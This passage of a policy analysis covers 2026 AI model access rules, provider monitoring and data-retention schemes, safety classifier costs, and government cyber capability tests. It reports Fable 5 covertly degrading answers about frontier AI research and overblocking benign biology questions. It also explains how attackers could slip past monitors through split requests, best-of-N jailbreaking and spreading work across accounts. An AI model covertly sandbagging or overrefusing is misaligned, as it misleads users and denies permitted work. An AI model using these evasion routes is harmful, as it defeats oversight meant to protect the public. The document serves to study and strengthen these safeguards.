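By mid-July the government's role had spread beyond the June emergency. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, according to CNBC's sources, Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak, while the White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

The White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline, but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials planned to exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption would spare small developers a review they could hardly afford, but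 a cheap model that became good at hacking could go unreviewed.

Critics on the right and left argued that the order amounted to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument in June, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made it in August. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy also helps large companies, because they have read the rules and most open-source developers have not. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

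On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord created no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. None of the four promises sets rules for choosing customers.

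The government kept a direct say over the most sensitive uses through the joint vetting for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier. The June restrictions have not become the norm for ordinary customers. In November both companies put newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on general sale.

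## Data retention for Claude Fable 5: which customers' use can be monitored

A company that buys access to Fable also accepts Anthropic's terms for storing its prompts and the model's answers. In June 2026 those terms kept some banks, hospitals and law firms from using the model, because Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its strongest models. By September Anthropic had begun to restore that option for some customers.

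### What records add to a check on each request

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example of an attack split into harmless-looking requests, reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. In one conversation, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software. In another, the same person asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for a break-in.

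Repetition is another pattern that a single request doesn't show. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker keeps resubmitting a prompt with small changes, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model answers. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

A provider can notice some of this without keeping any text. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention, so it can still see a long run of blocked requests. Retaining the text adds most when no classifier flagged the requests, as with the two in Houze's example, because Anthropic couldn't otherwise go back to them.

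### The 30-day rule

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days when customers use Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models it puts in the same class. The rule took effect on June 9, the day Fable 5 launched. It changed nothing for individual subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but it affected organisations with zero data retention, including those that bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Such an organisation could turn on retention in one workspace to use Fable there and keep zero retention for older models elsewhere.

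By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. It can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

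The choice of 30 days seems somewhat arbitrary. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time", but not for 30 days specifically. An attacker who waited six weeks between steps would escape a 30-day window unless a classifier had flagged an earlier step.

In effect, the rule rationed Fable by excluding organisations that couldn't let Anthropic hold their data, whatever they were willing to pay. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions, so the public lost an independent measurement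 of the model. Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that retention "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

### Why confidentiality matters

The strongest objection to data retention is that prompts may contain information about people who never agreed to its retention, such as a law firm client's secrets or a hospital patient's diagnosis. Many firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, inside financial information or drug safety reports. Under those rules, even a careful, approved reviewer at Anthropic is an outsider.

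A thief can also steal any stored copy, and a court can demand it. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data. A promise to delete records after 30 days therefore protects customers less than a promise not to store them, because a court can order the company to keep records it already has.

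Customers also have to trust the provider's judgement, since Anthropic decides what its systems flag, and neither it nor OpenAI had disclosed its specific criteria by early September. Anthropic therefore decides when its staff may read code from customers that compete with it in coding tools. The access log and the small number of reviewers reduce that risk but don't remove it.

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, allows a provider to store proprietary data if it has a legal basis and suitable contracts. Willing therefore overstates the objection in writing that such storage violates the GDPR. The Next Web is closer to the truth in calling retention by the provider "awkward to sign off". Many of the firms already kept sensitive records with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but adding Anthropic as another trusted holder of data meant notifying all their customers and updating contracts.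 This suggested a compromise in which the records would be kept somewhere the firm already trusted.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced that compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. It works as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and answers go into storage that the customer controls, such as its own Amazon or Google cloud account. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
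2. The customer can encrypt the records with its own keys. It also decides who may open them and logs each access.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, for signs of stolen credentials, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended.
4. If the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a warning called a Safety Case. The customer's security team collects it from storage or through an API. It contains no prompts or answers.
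5. The team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read them.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that software has to decrypt the records before it can scan them, so keeping employees from seeing the records doesn't keep out the provider's systems. The customer has to trust that the software sends out nothing more than it should. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, the cloud company runs the safeguards on Amazon Bedrock and Google's own Claude service, and the data stays in that company's environment. Customers there have to trust Amazon or Google with the data instead of Anthropic.

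Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the safeguards are free and leave API prices and rate limits unchanged, although customers pay their cloud provider for storage. But Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that customers using the new arrangement can't submit new jobs to the half-price batch service. The law firm in the earlier example would therefore pay $104 instead of $52 to have Fable 5.2 summarise its 1,000 contracts, and Anthropic couldn't save the job for a time when chips were idle.

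### Zero retention in the meantime

Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, and later extended this to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the arrangement to a customer's internal business applications, though some products built on Claude may offer it to their own business customers. Classifiers still check every request, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, for instance in response to misuse.

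Enterprise Frontier Safeguards isn't generally available yet. Anthropic opened a public beta on November 23 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers, but this applies only to customers Anthropic accepts. Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that submitting it doesn't guarantee access. Support for Microsoft's cloud was still to come in late November, and in early December Anthropic's instructions for vetted security users still described general availability as a future event.

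So for the 83 days between the announcement and the beta, Anthropic accepted for some customers the gap that the June rule was meant to close. It may have judged that large regulated firms were unlikely to misuse the model, but competition probably mattered too. Less than two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had promised to keep zero retention. The Next Web reported that The Wall Street Journal read this promise as an attempt to win over unhappy Anthropic customers.

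Zero retention also has exceptions. Anthropic stores files until the customer deletes them or they expire, and it keeps data from its code-execution tool for up to 30 days. A customer's zero-retention arrangement doesn't cover data sent through these features, and Anthropic tells customers not to rely on the API to block the features, so a company can leave records with Anthropic without meaning to.

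### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, on August 19. OpenAI keeps API customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default, but it can approve a customer for zero retention. The new system is meant to find patterns across zero-retention customers' requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

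| | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the records are | Customer's cloud account | Customer's storage, or encrypted on OpenAI's |
| Who holds the keys | Customer, if it chooses | Customer, for records on OpenAI's storage |
| What the software reads | A rolling window of traffic | Related requests, read together |
| Who receives a warning | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI sees only category and severity |
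| Who may read flagged content | Customer's staff | Customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

The row on warnings matters most for safety. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company can use its limited signal to decide whether to act against a customer, so it doesn't have to wait for the customer to admit a problem. But OpenAI can't tell from a label such as "cyber, high severity" whether the customer is a thief or a tester with permission, so it may have to either risk cutting off an honest customer or wait for an explanation.

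OpenAI also makes exceptions to zero retention. It keeps suspect images for manual review because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. The company also reserves the right to move a customer off zero retention for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read content that classifiers flag. It must warn the customer in writing first. This is fair to an honest company with one bad employee, but it gives a dishonest company time to stop or hide what it is doing.

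The version that uses OpenAI's own storage may also leave gaps. OpenAI says that it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for some services. If it keeps only those, its software can't link a harmless-looking request outside the sample to other requests.

OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September, and by late November its documentation listed the system among the controls that approved customers can use. It also refers to a technical white paper, which customers didn't have when the preview came out. A white paper lets outsiders examine the design, but they need an independent audit to confirm that the software follows it. Neither company had published such an audit by early September.

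### Three ways to count coverage

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a provider handles a million requests. It retains 70% of them itself, customers keep 20% in their own storage, and the provider checks the other 10% on arrival and then discards them. The monitoring software reads each customer's storage separately, and classifiers flag one request in 1,000.

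| What counts as covered | Requests | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked on arrival | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Linkable to the same customer's other requests | 900,000 | 90% |
| Linkable across customers | 700,000 | 70% |
| Kept where the provider's staff could review them | 700,000 | 70% |
| Flagged, and so open to staff under a rule like Anthropic's | 700 | 0.07% |

If the software could also compare records held by different customers, the share that could be linked across customers would rise to 90%, but the provider's staff could still review at most 70%. In its September announcement, Anthropic promises monitoring "across time and accounts" but doesn't say whether that includes accounts at different companies.

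The provider could connect fewer than 70% of attacks spread over several companies. If an attacker splits the work between accounts at two customers, the provider needs both halves to link them. If the accounts are chosen at random in proportion to use, it has both in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases. With three customers, it has all the parts in 34%. A provider could therefore truthfully say that it checks every request and still be unable to link most of these attacks.

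An attacker who knew the arrangements would prefer the 10% of traffic that leaves no record. This access is harder to get because providers approve customers for zero retention, so a criminal would usually have to work for an approved company or use its stolen credentials.

### Who is watched least

Large regulated companies have the most influence over how Anthropic monitors them. Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide. Eight members of a security group for large financial firms helped define who would hold the keys and when a person could view the data. Help Net Security describes the 100-plus customers as a self-selected group of large buyers, so their agreement is weak evidence of what smaller firms need.

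A small clinic has much the same duty to its patients as a large hospital. It can ask Anthropic for the new terms, but it had less chance to shape them and may not have a security team to handle the warnings. Individual subscribers can't ask for such terms at either company. Anthropic keeps a record when someone on a $20 plan describes an illness to Claude, but it may not keep one when a bank asks about its own software.

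This difference is partly reasonable. A bank has a known identity, a regulator and its own controls on employees, while a new subscriber may be anyone. But large companies have thousands of employees and many accounts for criminals to steal, so their size doesn't justify monitoring their accounts less, even though it is a reason to trust their management more than an individual subscriber.

The most worrying combination is a retention exemption with weaker safeguards against hacking. Vetted security users generally accept retention in exchange for weaker safeguards. But under rules Anthropic published in October, an organisation that already has a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use its approved security access with zero retention for internal work. In the test described earlier, the safeguards for Red Team Access blocked none of 50 hacking tasks. An organisation with both Red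 Team Access and the exemption would have a powerful model, few blocks and no stored conversations for Anthropic staff to examine. Anthropic should require these organisations to use the new customer-held storage as soon as it works on their platform. They would keep their confidentiality, and the software could at least link their requests.

### Whether customers will act on warnings

Customers have good reasons to investigate when they are the victims, such as when someone steals a bank's credentials or an agent breaks into the bank's own database. The bank's staff can also judge many cases better than Anthropic could, because they know which tests their managers approved and which employees are on holiday.

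A company has less incentive to act on misuse when the victim is someone else. If an employee uses the company's account to attack a competitor, reporting the attack could expose the company to a lawsuit and end its access to Claude. If the company's managers ordered the attack, the warning about it goes to the people responsible. Anthropic's classifiers still check each request, but the reason for keeping records was that these classifiers fail to recognise attacks split into small pieces.

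Honest companies may also struggle with the work of reviewing warnings. Suppose a company runs a million sessions a month, ten of them malicious. Software that catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce about nine real warnings and 1,000 false ones. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about 250 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job. A 20-person firm, unlike a large bank, probably can't hire people for this. Fewer than 1% of the warnings would be real, so a tired reviewer could easily start closing them unread.

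Anthropic could measure the problem without reading anyone's data. It could ask customers to let it add harmless test cases to their warnings, then record how many the customers find and how quickly they respond. It could also publish the share of real Safety Cases that customers answer within, say, two days. Until it has results like these, Anthropic should receive the category and severity of each warning, as OpenAI does. That would reveal no prompts, and it would let Anthropic follow up when a customer doesn't respond to a serious case.

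## Safety classifiers: what it costs to check every request

Safety classifiers check even the requests that a provider doesn't store, and they run on the same scarce chips as the model. A classifier as capable as the model it guards could double the cost of a request, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026).

A provider with a fixed number of chips serves fewer customers if it checks requests more thoroughly. If checking adds 20% to the compute each request uses, the same chips can serve only 1/1.2 = 83% as many requests. To recover the other 17%, the provider could check a sample of requests, check only some of its models, or use a smaller and weaker classifier, but each of these reduces monitoring coverage.

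### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained from a written list of rules, or constitution. For example, the rules for chemistry allow a question about common medicines but not one about buying restricted chemicals. A language model used the rules to write example requests and answers. Anthropic then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers token by token, so the second could stop an answer partway through.

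The prototype was hard to break but impractical. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 183 active participants succeeded, though they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, and its classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded.

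A later version used classifiers based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised compute costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations sampled. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) notes that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. In a week-long public trial in February 2025, one entrant found a universal jailbreak.

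With a 23.7% overhead, a fixed stock of chips serves 19% fewer requests. If inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, a provider would make up the loss in about two months. Shrinking the classifier further would have saved compute but caught fewer attacks, because Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers consistently caught more.

### Probes and cascades

Newer systems avoid much of this cost by reusing work the model has already done. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small calculation on those numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, estimates the probability *p* that a conversation is harmful:

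p = σ(w·a + b)

- a is the list of activations for the current token.
- w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. Training sets both, using harmful and harmless examples.
- σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

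A cascade combines a cheap check on every request with an expensive check on the suspicious ones. Its expected cost per request is:

C = c1 + f·c2

- c1 is the cost of the first check.
- c2 is the cost of the second check.
- f is the share of requests that the first check sends on to the second.

Suppose the first check uses 0.1% as much compute as serving the request, the second uses 20%, and the first sends 2% of traffic to the second. Together they add an average of 0.1% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.5% to the compute needed for serving, compared with 20% if the second check ran on everything. The provider keeps 99.5% of its serving capacity instead of 83%.

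The saving depends on f, the share of requests that the first check sends on. If f is 10%, the total rises to 2.1%, and at 50% it is 10.1%. A provider can lower f by raising the first check's threshold for flagging a request, but the second check never receives the dangerous requests that the first one misses. If each check catches 95% of the dangerous requests it receives, the cascade catches only about 90%. Designers therefore let the first check raise many false alarms and rely on the second to clear them.

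### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced Anthropic's separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that reads both together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. The combined classifier caught more attacks but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and finally replaced that smaller one with a probe.

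| System | Compute, relative to the older system | Serious failures per 1,000 test attempts | Refusals in production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older system | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious failure means an attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

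The cost formula reproduces the savings in the table's last two rows. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and sent on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used (1/3 + 0.1) × c2 = 0.43 × c2. The probe used almost no compute and sent on 5.5%, for a total of 0.055 × c2, about an eighth as much as with the small classifier.

The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. For requests it sends on to the classifier, the final score is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. Combining them works well because they tend to make different mistakes.

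The paper's largest claimed reduction in compute, a hundredfold, comes from a separate test on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated each system to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. A probe backed by a small classifier stopped more attacks than the classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute. The probe uses almost no compute, so it must have sent only about 1% of exchanges to the classifier. At the 5.5% it sent on in production, the reduction is about 18-fold compared with running the classifier on every exchange.

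Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the classifiers' total overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.0. But the production trial in December 2025 used the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model. The same classifier adds proportionally more to the cost of serving a smaller model, so the relative overhead looks highest on the cheap models that free users get.

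Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the older system's production rate of 0.073%, the drop is only 32%, and the cascade without a probe refused even fewer requests than the newest system. The evidence that the newest system is harder to break is also weak. Testers found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence for the large saving in compute is much stronger.

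### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on a harder problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests closely resemble ordinary security work and even programming. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the classifier. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they instructed to classify requests.

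| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Attacks in short prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |

To compare systems, the researchers combined such errors into a single weighted error, which counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Flash had a slightly lower weighted error than the probe, 2.0% against 2.6%. A cascade that used the probe's result when the probe was confident, and sent the other requests (about 8%) to Flash, did better than either. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is uncertain.

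Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If all requests were equally long, sending 8% of them to Flash would cut the cost only about twelvefold. Either the requests sent to Flash were shorter than average, or the 8% and one-fiftieth figures describe different settings of the cascade.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because the harmful part was a small fraction of the text. The selected probe instead picks out the most suspicious short stretch. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

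Google has since added probes to the public version of Gemini. But a probe that misses a quarter of the attacks that build up over a conversation is a poor substitute for the records described in the previous section.

### Other dangers, long tasks and busy hours

These results may not carry over to other kinds of misuse, because Anthropic tested its system on weapons of mass destruction and Google tested its probes mainly on cyberattacks. The 0.05% refusal rate on Sonnet 4.5 didn't predict how often Fable 5 would block harmless biology questions six months later, when Anthropic restricted a much wider range of biology topics.

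In the test behind the hundredfold saving, Anthropic cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, which is less than a typical coding agent sends in one request. Google tested prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens but checked only what users sent, so its study doesn't show whether a probe would detect an agent going wrong halfway through a job.

Neither study measured what happens when a provider runs out of chips for checking requests. Suppose a provider normally sends 2% of requests to its second check and has enough chips to check 3%. If an increase in security work pushes the share to 6%, the provider can check only half of those requests. It can delay the rest, refuse them, or answer them without the second check. Under commercial pressure, the last option is tempting because no customer would complain.

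A provider could also plan for such moments by using a monitor whose strength rises with the compute available, like the one in *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025). It starts as a linear probe, then adds terms for pairs of activations, then for groups of three, and so on. The provider can stop after any term. On four open models with up to 30 billion parameters, this improved accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe for some kinds of harmful request. The paper presents the design as a way to use extra compute for more safety, but a provider short of chips could use it to monitor less. This would probably save little, because even the stronger settings use far less compute than running the model. Cutting the second check in a cascade would save much more.

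Neither these studies nor Anthropic's descriptions of its safeguards cited in this section report a provider reducing checks when capacity was short. Anthropic says its classifiers run on every request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 and to Fable 5 and 5.1, and that for the Opus models they also run on everything the model reads, including files and search results. But a company can check every request and still vary how many it sends to the stronger classifier. Providers could show whether they do this when capacity is short by publishing the hourly share of requests that received each check and letting an auditor confirm the figures.

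Safety checks already differ between models. Anthropic has told developers that Claude Sonnet 4 uses different safety measures from Sonnet 4.5 and may accept harmless requests that the newer model blocks. The difference is reasonable if the older model is less dangerous, but it would be harder to defend if the only reason were the cost of checking.

### Wrongly blocked users

Even with cheaper computation, developers still have to decide where to draw the line between dangerous and harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it believes are probably harmless, and calls this its safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in the week of the launch, asking "What is protein?" was enough to send a user to a weaker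 model.

Anthropic sorts cyber uses into four categories. Fable's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses that professionals also need, such as developing exploits. They are meant to allow benign uses, such as debugging. The fourth category, between high-risk and benign, is low-risk work that mostly helps defenders, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow much of this work but still blocks a large fraction of it.

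An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are wrongly refused most often. If a system wrongly refuses 0.05% of all requests, and all of those refusals are in the 1% of requests that concern chemistry, then it wrongly refuses 5% of chemistry requests. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. In Google's test, the selected probe flagged about one in fifteen legitimate security questions.

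A false alarm does more harm if the user can't see it. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Fable 5's launch documentation, the model would quietly weaken its answers to requests about building frontier AI models. A researcher could have published a poor result without knowing that Anthropic had caused it. After a day of protests, Anthropic agreed to send such requests openly to Opus 4.8 instead.

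Blocking too many requests may even save a provider compute, since blocked requests go to a less capable model that probably needs fewer chips. A provider short of capacity would then have less reason to fix false alarms quickly. Anthropic has still reduced them. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that an August update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. People asking ordinary health questions benefited most, while professional work in virology, toxicology and drug development still went to Opus 5. In September Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1's safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's.

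Anthropic is also beginning to consider how much it trusts an account when its classifiers judge a request. This could spare established customers many false alarms, much as vetting does for security professionals. New users asking the same question would still get the full safety margin.

### Work that still needs people

The August update took several weeks of human effort. Staff rewrote the biology rules in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then retrained and retested the classifier. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cyber safeguards. After the June shutdown, it began setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of new jailbreaks.

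Reviewing flagged requests also takes people, and switching to a classifier that uses less compute doesn't reduce the number of flags. A classifier that flags 0.05% of ten million daily requests produces 5,000 flags a day. If each took five minutes to review, the company would need about 52 people working eight-hour days with no breaks. It will more likely review a small fraction and let the classifier's decision stand for the rest, so most wrongly blocked users will never have a person look at their case.

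## Government capability tests: how the computing budget affects what testers find

Companies and governments restrict a model largely because of what tests show it can do, as with OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra. The results depend on how much inference compute the tester uses. A model that fails a hacking task with 10 million tokens may complete it with 50 million, an effect researchers call inference scaling. A test run with little compute can therefore understate what a wealthy customer could do with the same model.

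### How extra compute raises a score

*More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two ways to use a larger computing budget. Testers can give an agent one long run, which lets it explore, check its work and recover from mistakes. They can also give it several shorter runs, one after another or in parallel, so that it starts fresh each time, and count the task as solved if any run succeeds.

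AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount:

s(B) = s(B₀) + k·log₂(B/B₀)

- s(B) is the success rate with a budget of B tokens.
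- B₀ is the starting budget.
- k is the gain from each doubling.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points to the success rate (k). At the same rate, reaching 50% would take about 660 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 2 million could easily conclude that the model was harmless.

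The budget also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, the longest task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. At 80% reliability, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon for hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts them off first. Progress also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

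AISI still uses the 2.5 million cap to compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a horizon.

Extra compute helps much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. Scores on difficult mathematics problems rose by about 12 percentage points when the budget went from 1 million tokens to 10 million. On a medical test, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can do this when hacking, for example by seeing whether a login works, so the budget matters more there than in many other fields.

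### AISI's simulated networks

AISI tests whether models can carry out longer attacks on simulated company networks. The first of these tests, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model starts with access to part of it. No model completed the test with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026, and averaged 22 steps across its ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed a second network, Cooling Tower. By December, AISI had a much harder network, Zero Energy.

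| Model | Network | Complete successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

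Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better on The Last Ones about 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence that it had improved. The gap between Sol and the Astra models is too large to be due to chance.

AISI built the Zero Energy test network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. Earlier networks contained a weak path planted for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether models can find a way in that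 nobody planted.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

Three conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't describe what the public can do with them. No security team was watching, and a real one would have had 15 hours to notice a typical attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that a setup error gave the model extra access. Repeating the test with the error fixed would show how much that access mattered.

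The result still supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which also applies to a model that can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. That definition sets no limit on cost, so a $1 million attack would count the same as a $168 one.

A $168 attack costs less than a month of a $200 subscription, and the $500 monthly limit on OpenAI's lowest API tier would cover almost three such attacks. Protection against a single attack of this kind therefore depends mostly on the safeguards that AISI switched off, rather than on rationing.

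### Many short runs or a few long ones

Suppose a tester has 300 million tokens to find out whether a model can do two tasks. The first is a long attack, like The Last Ones, that needs at least 30 million tokens and that the model completes in 30% of long runs. The second is a short task that the model completes in 5% of runs, however many tokens it has. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one success.

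| How the tester divides the budget | Long attack | Short task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 runs of 10 million tokens | 0% | 79% |
| 3 runs of 100 million tokens | 66% | 14% |
| 10 runs of 10 million and 2 of 100 million | 51% | 46% |

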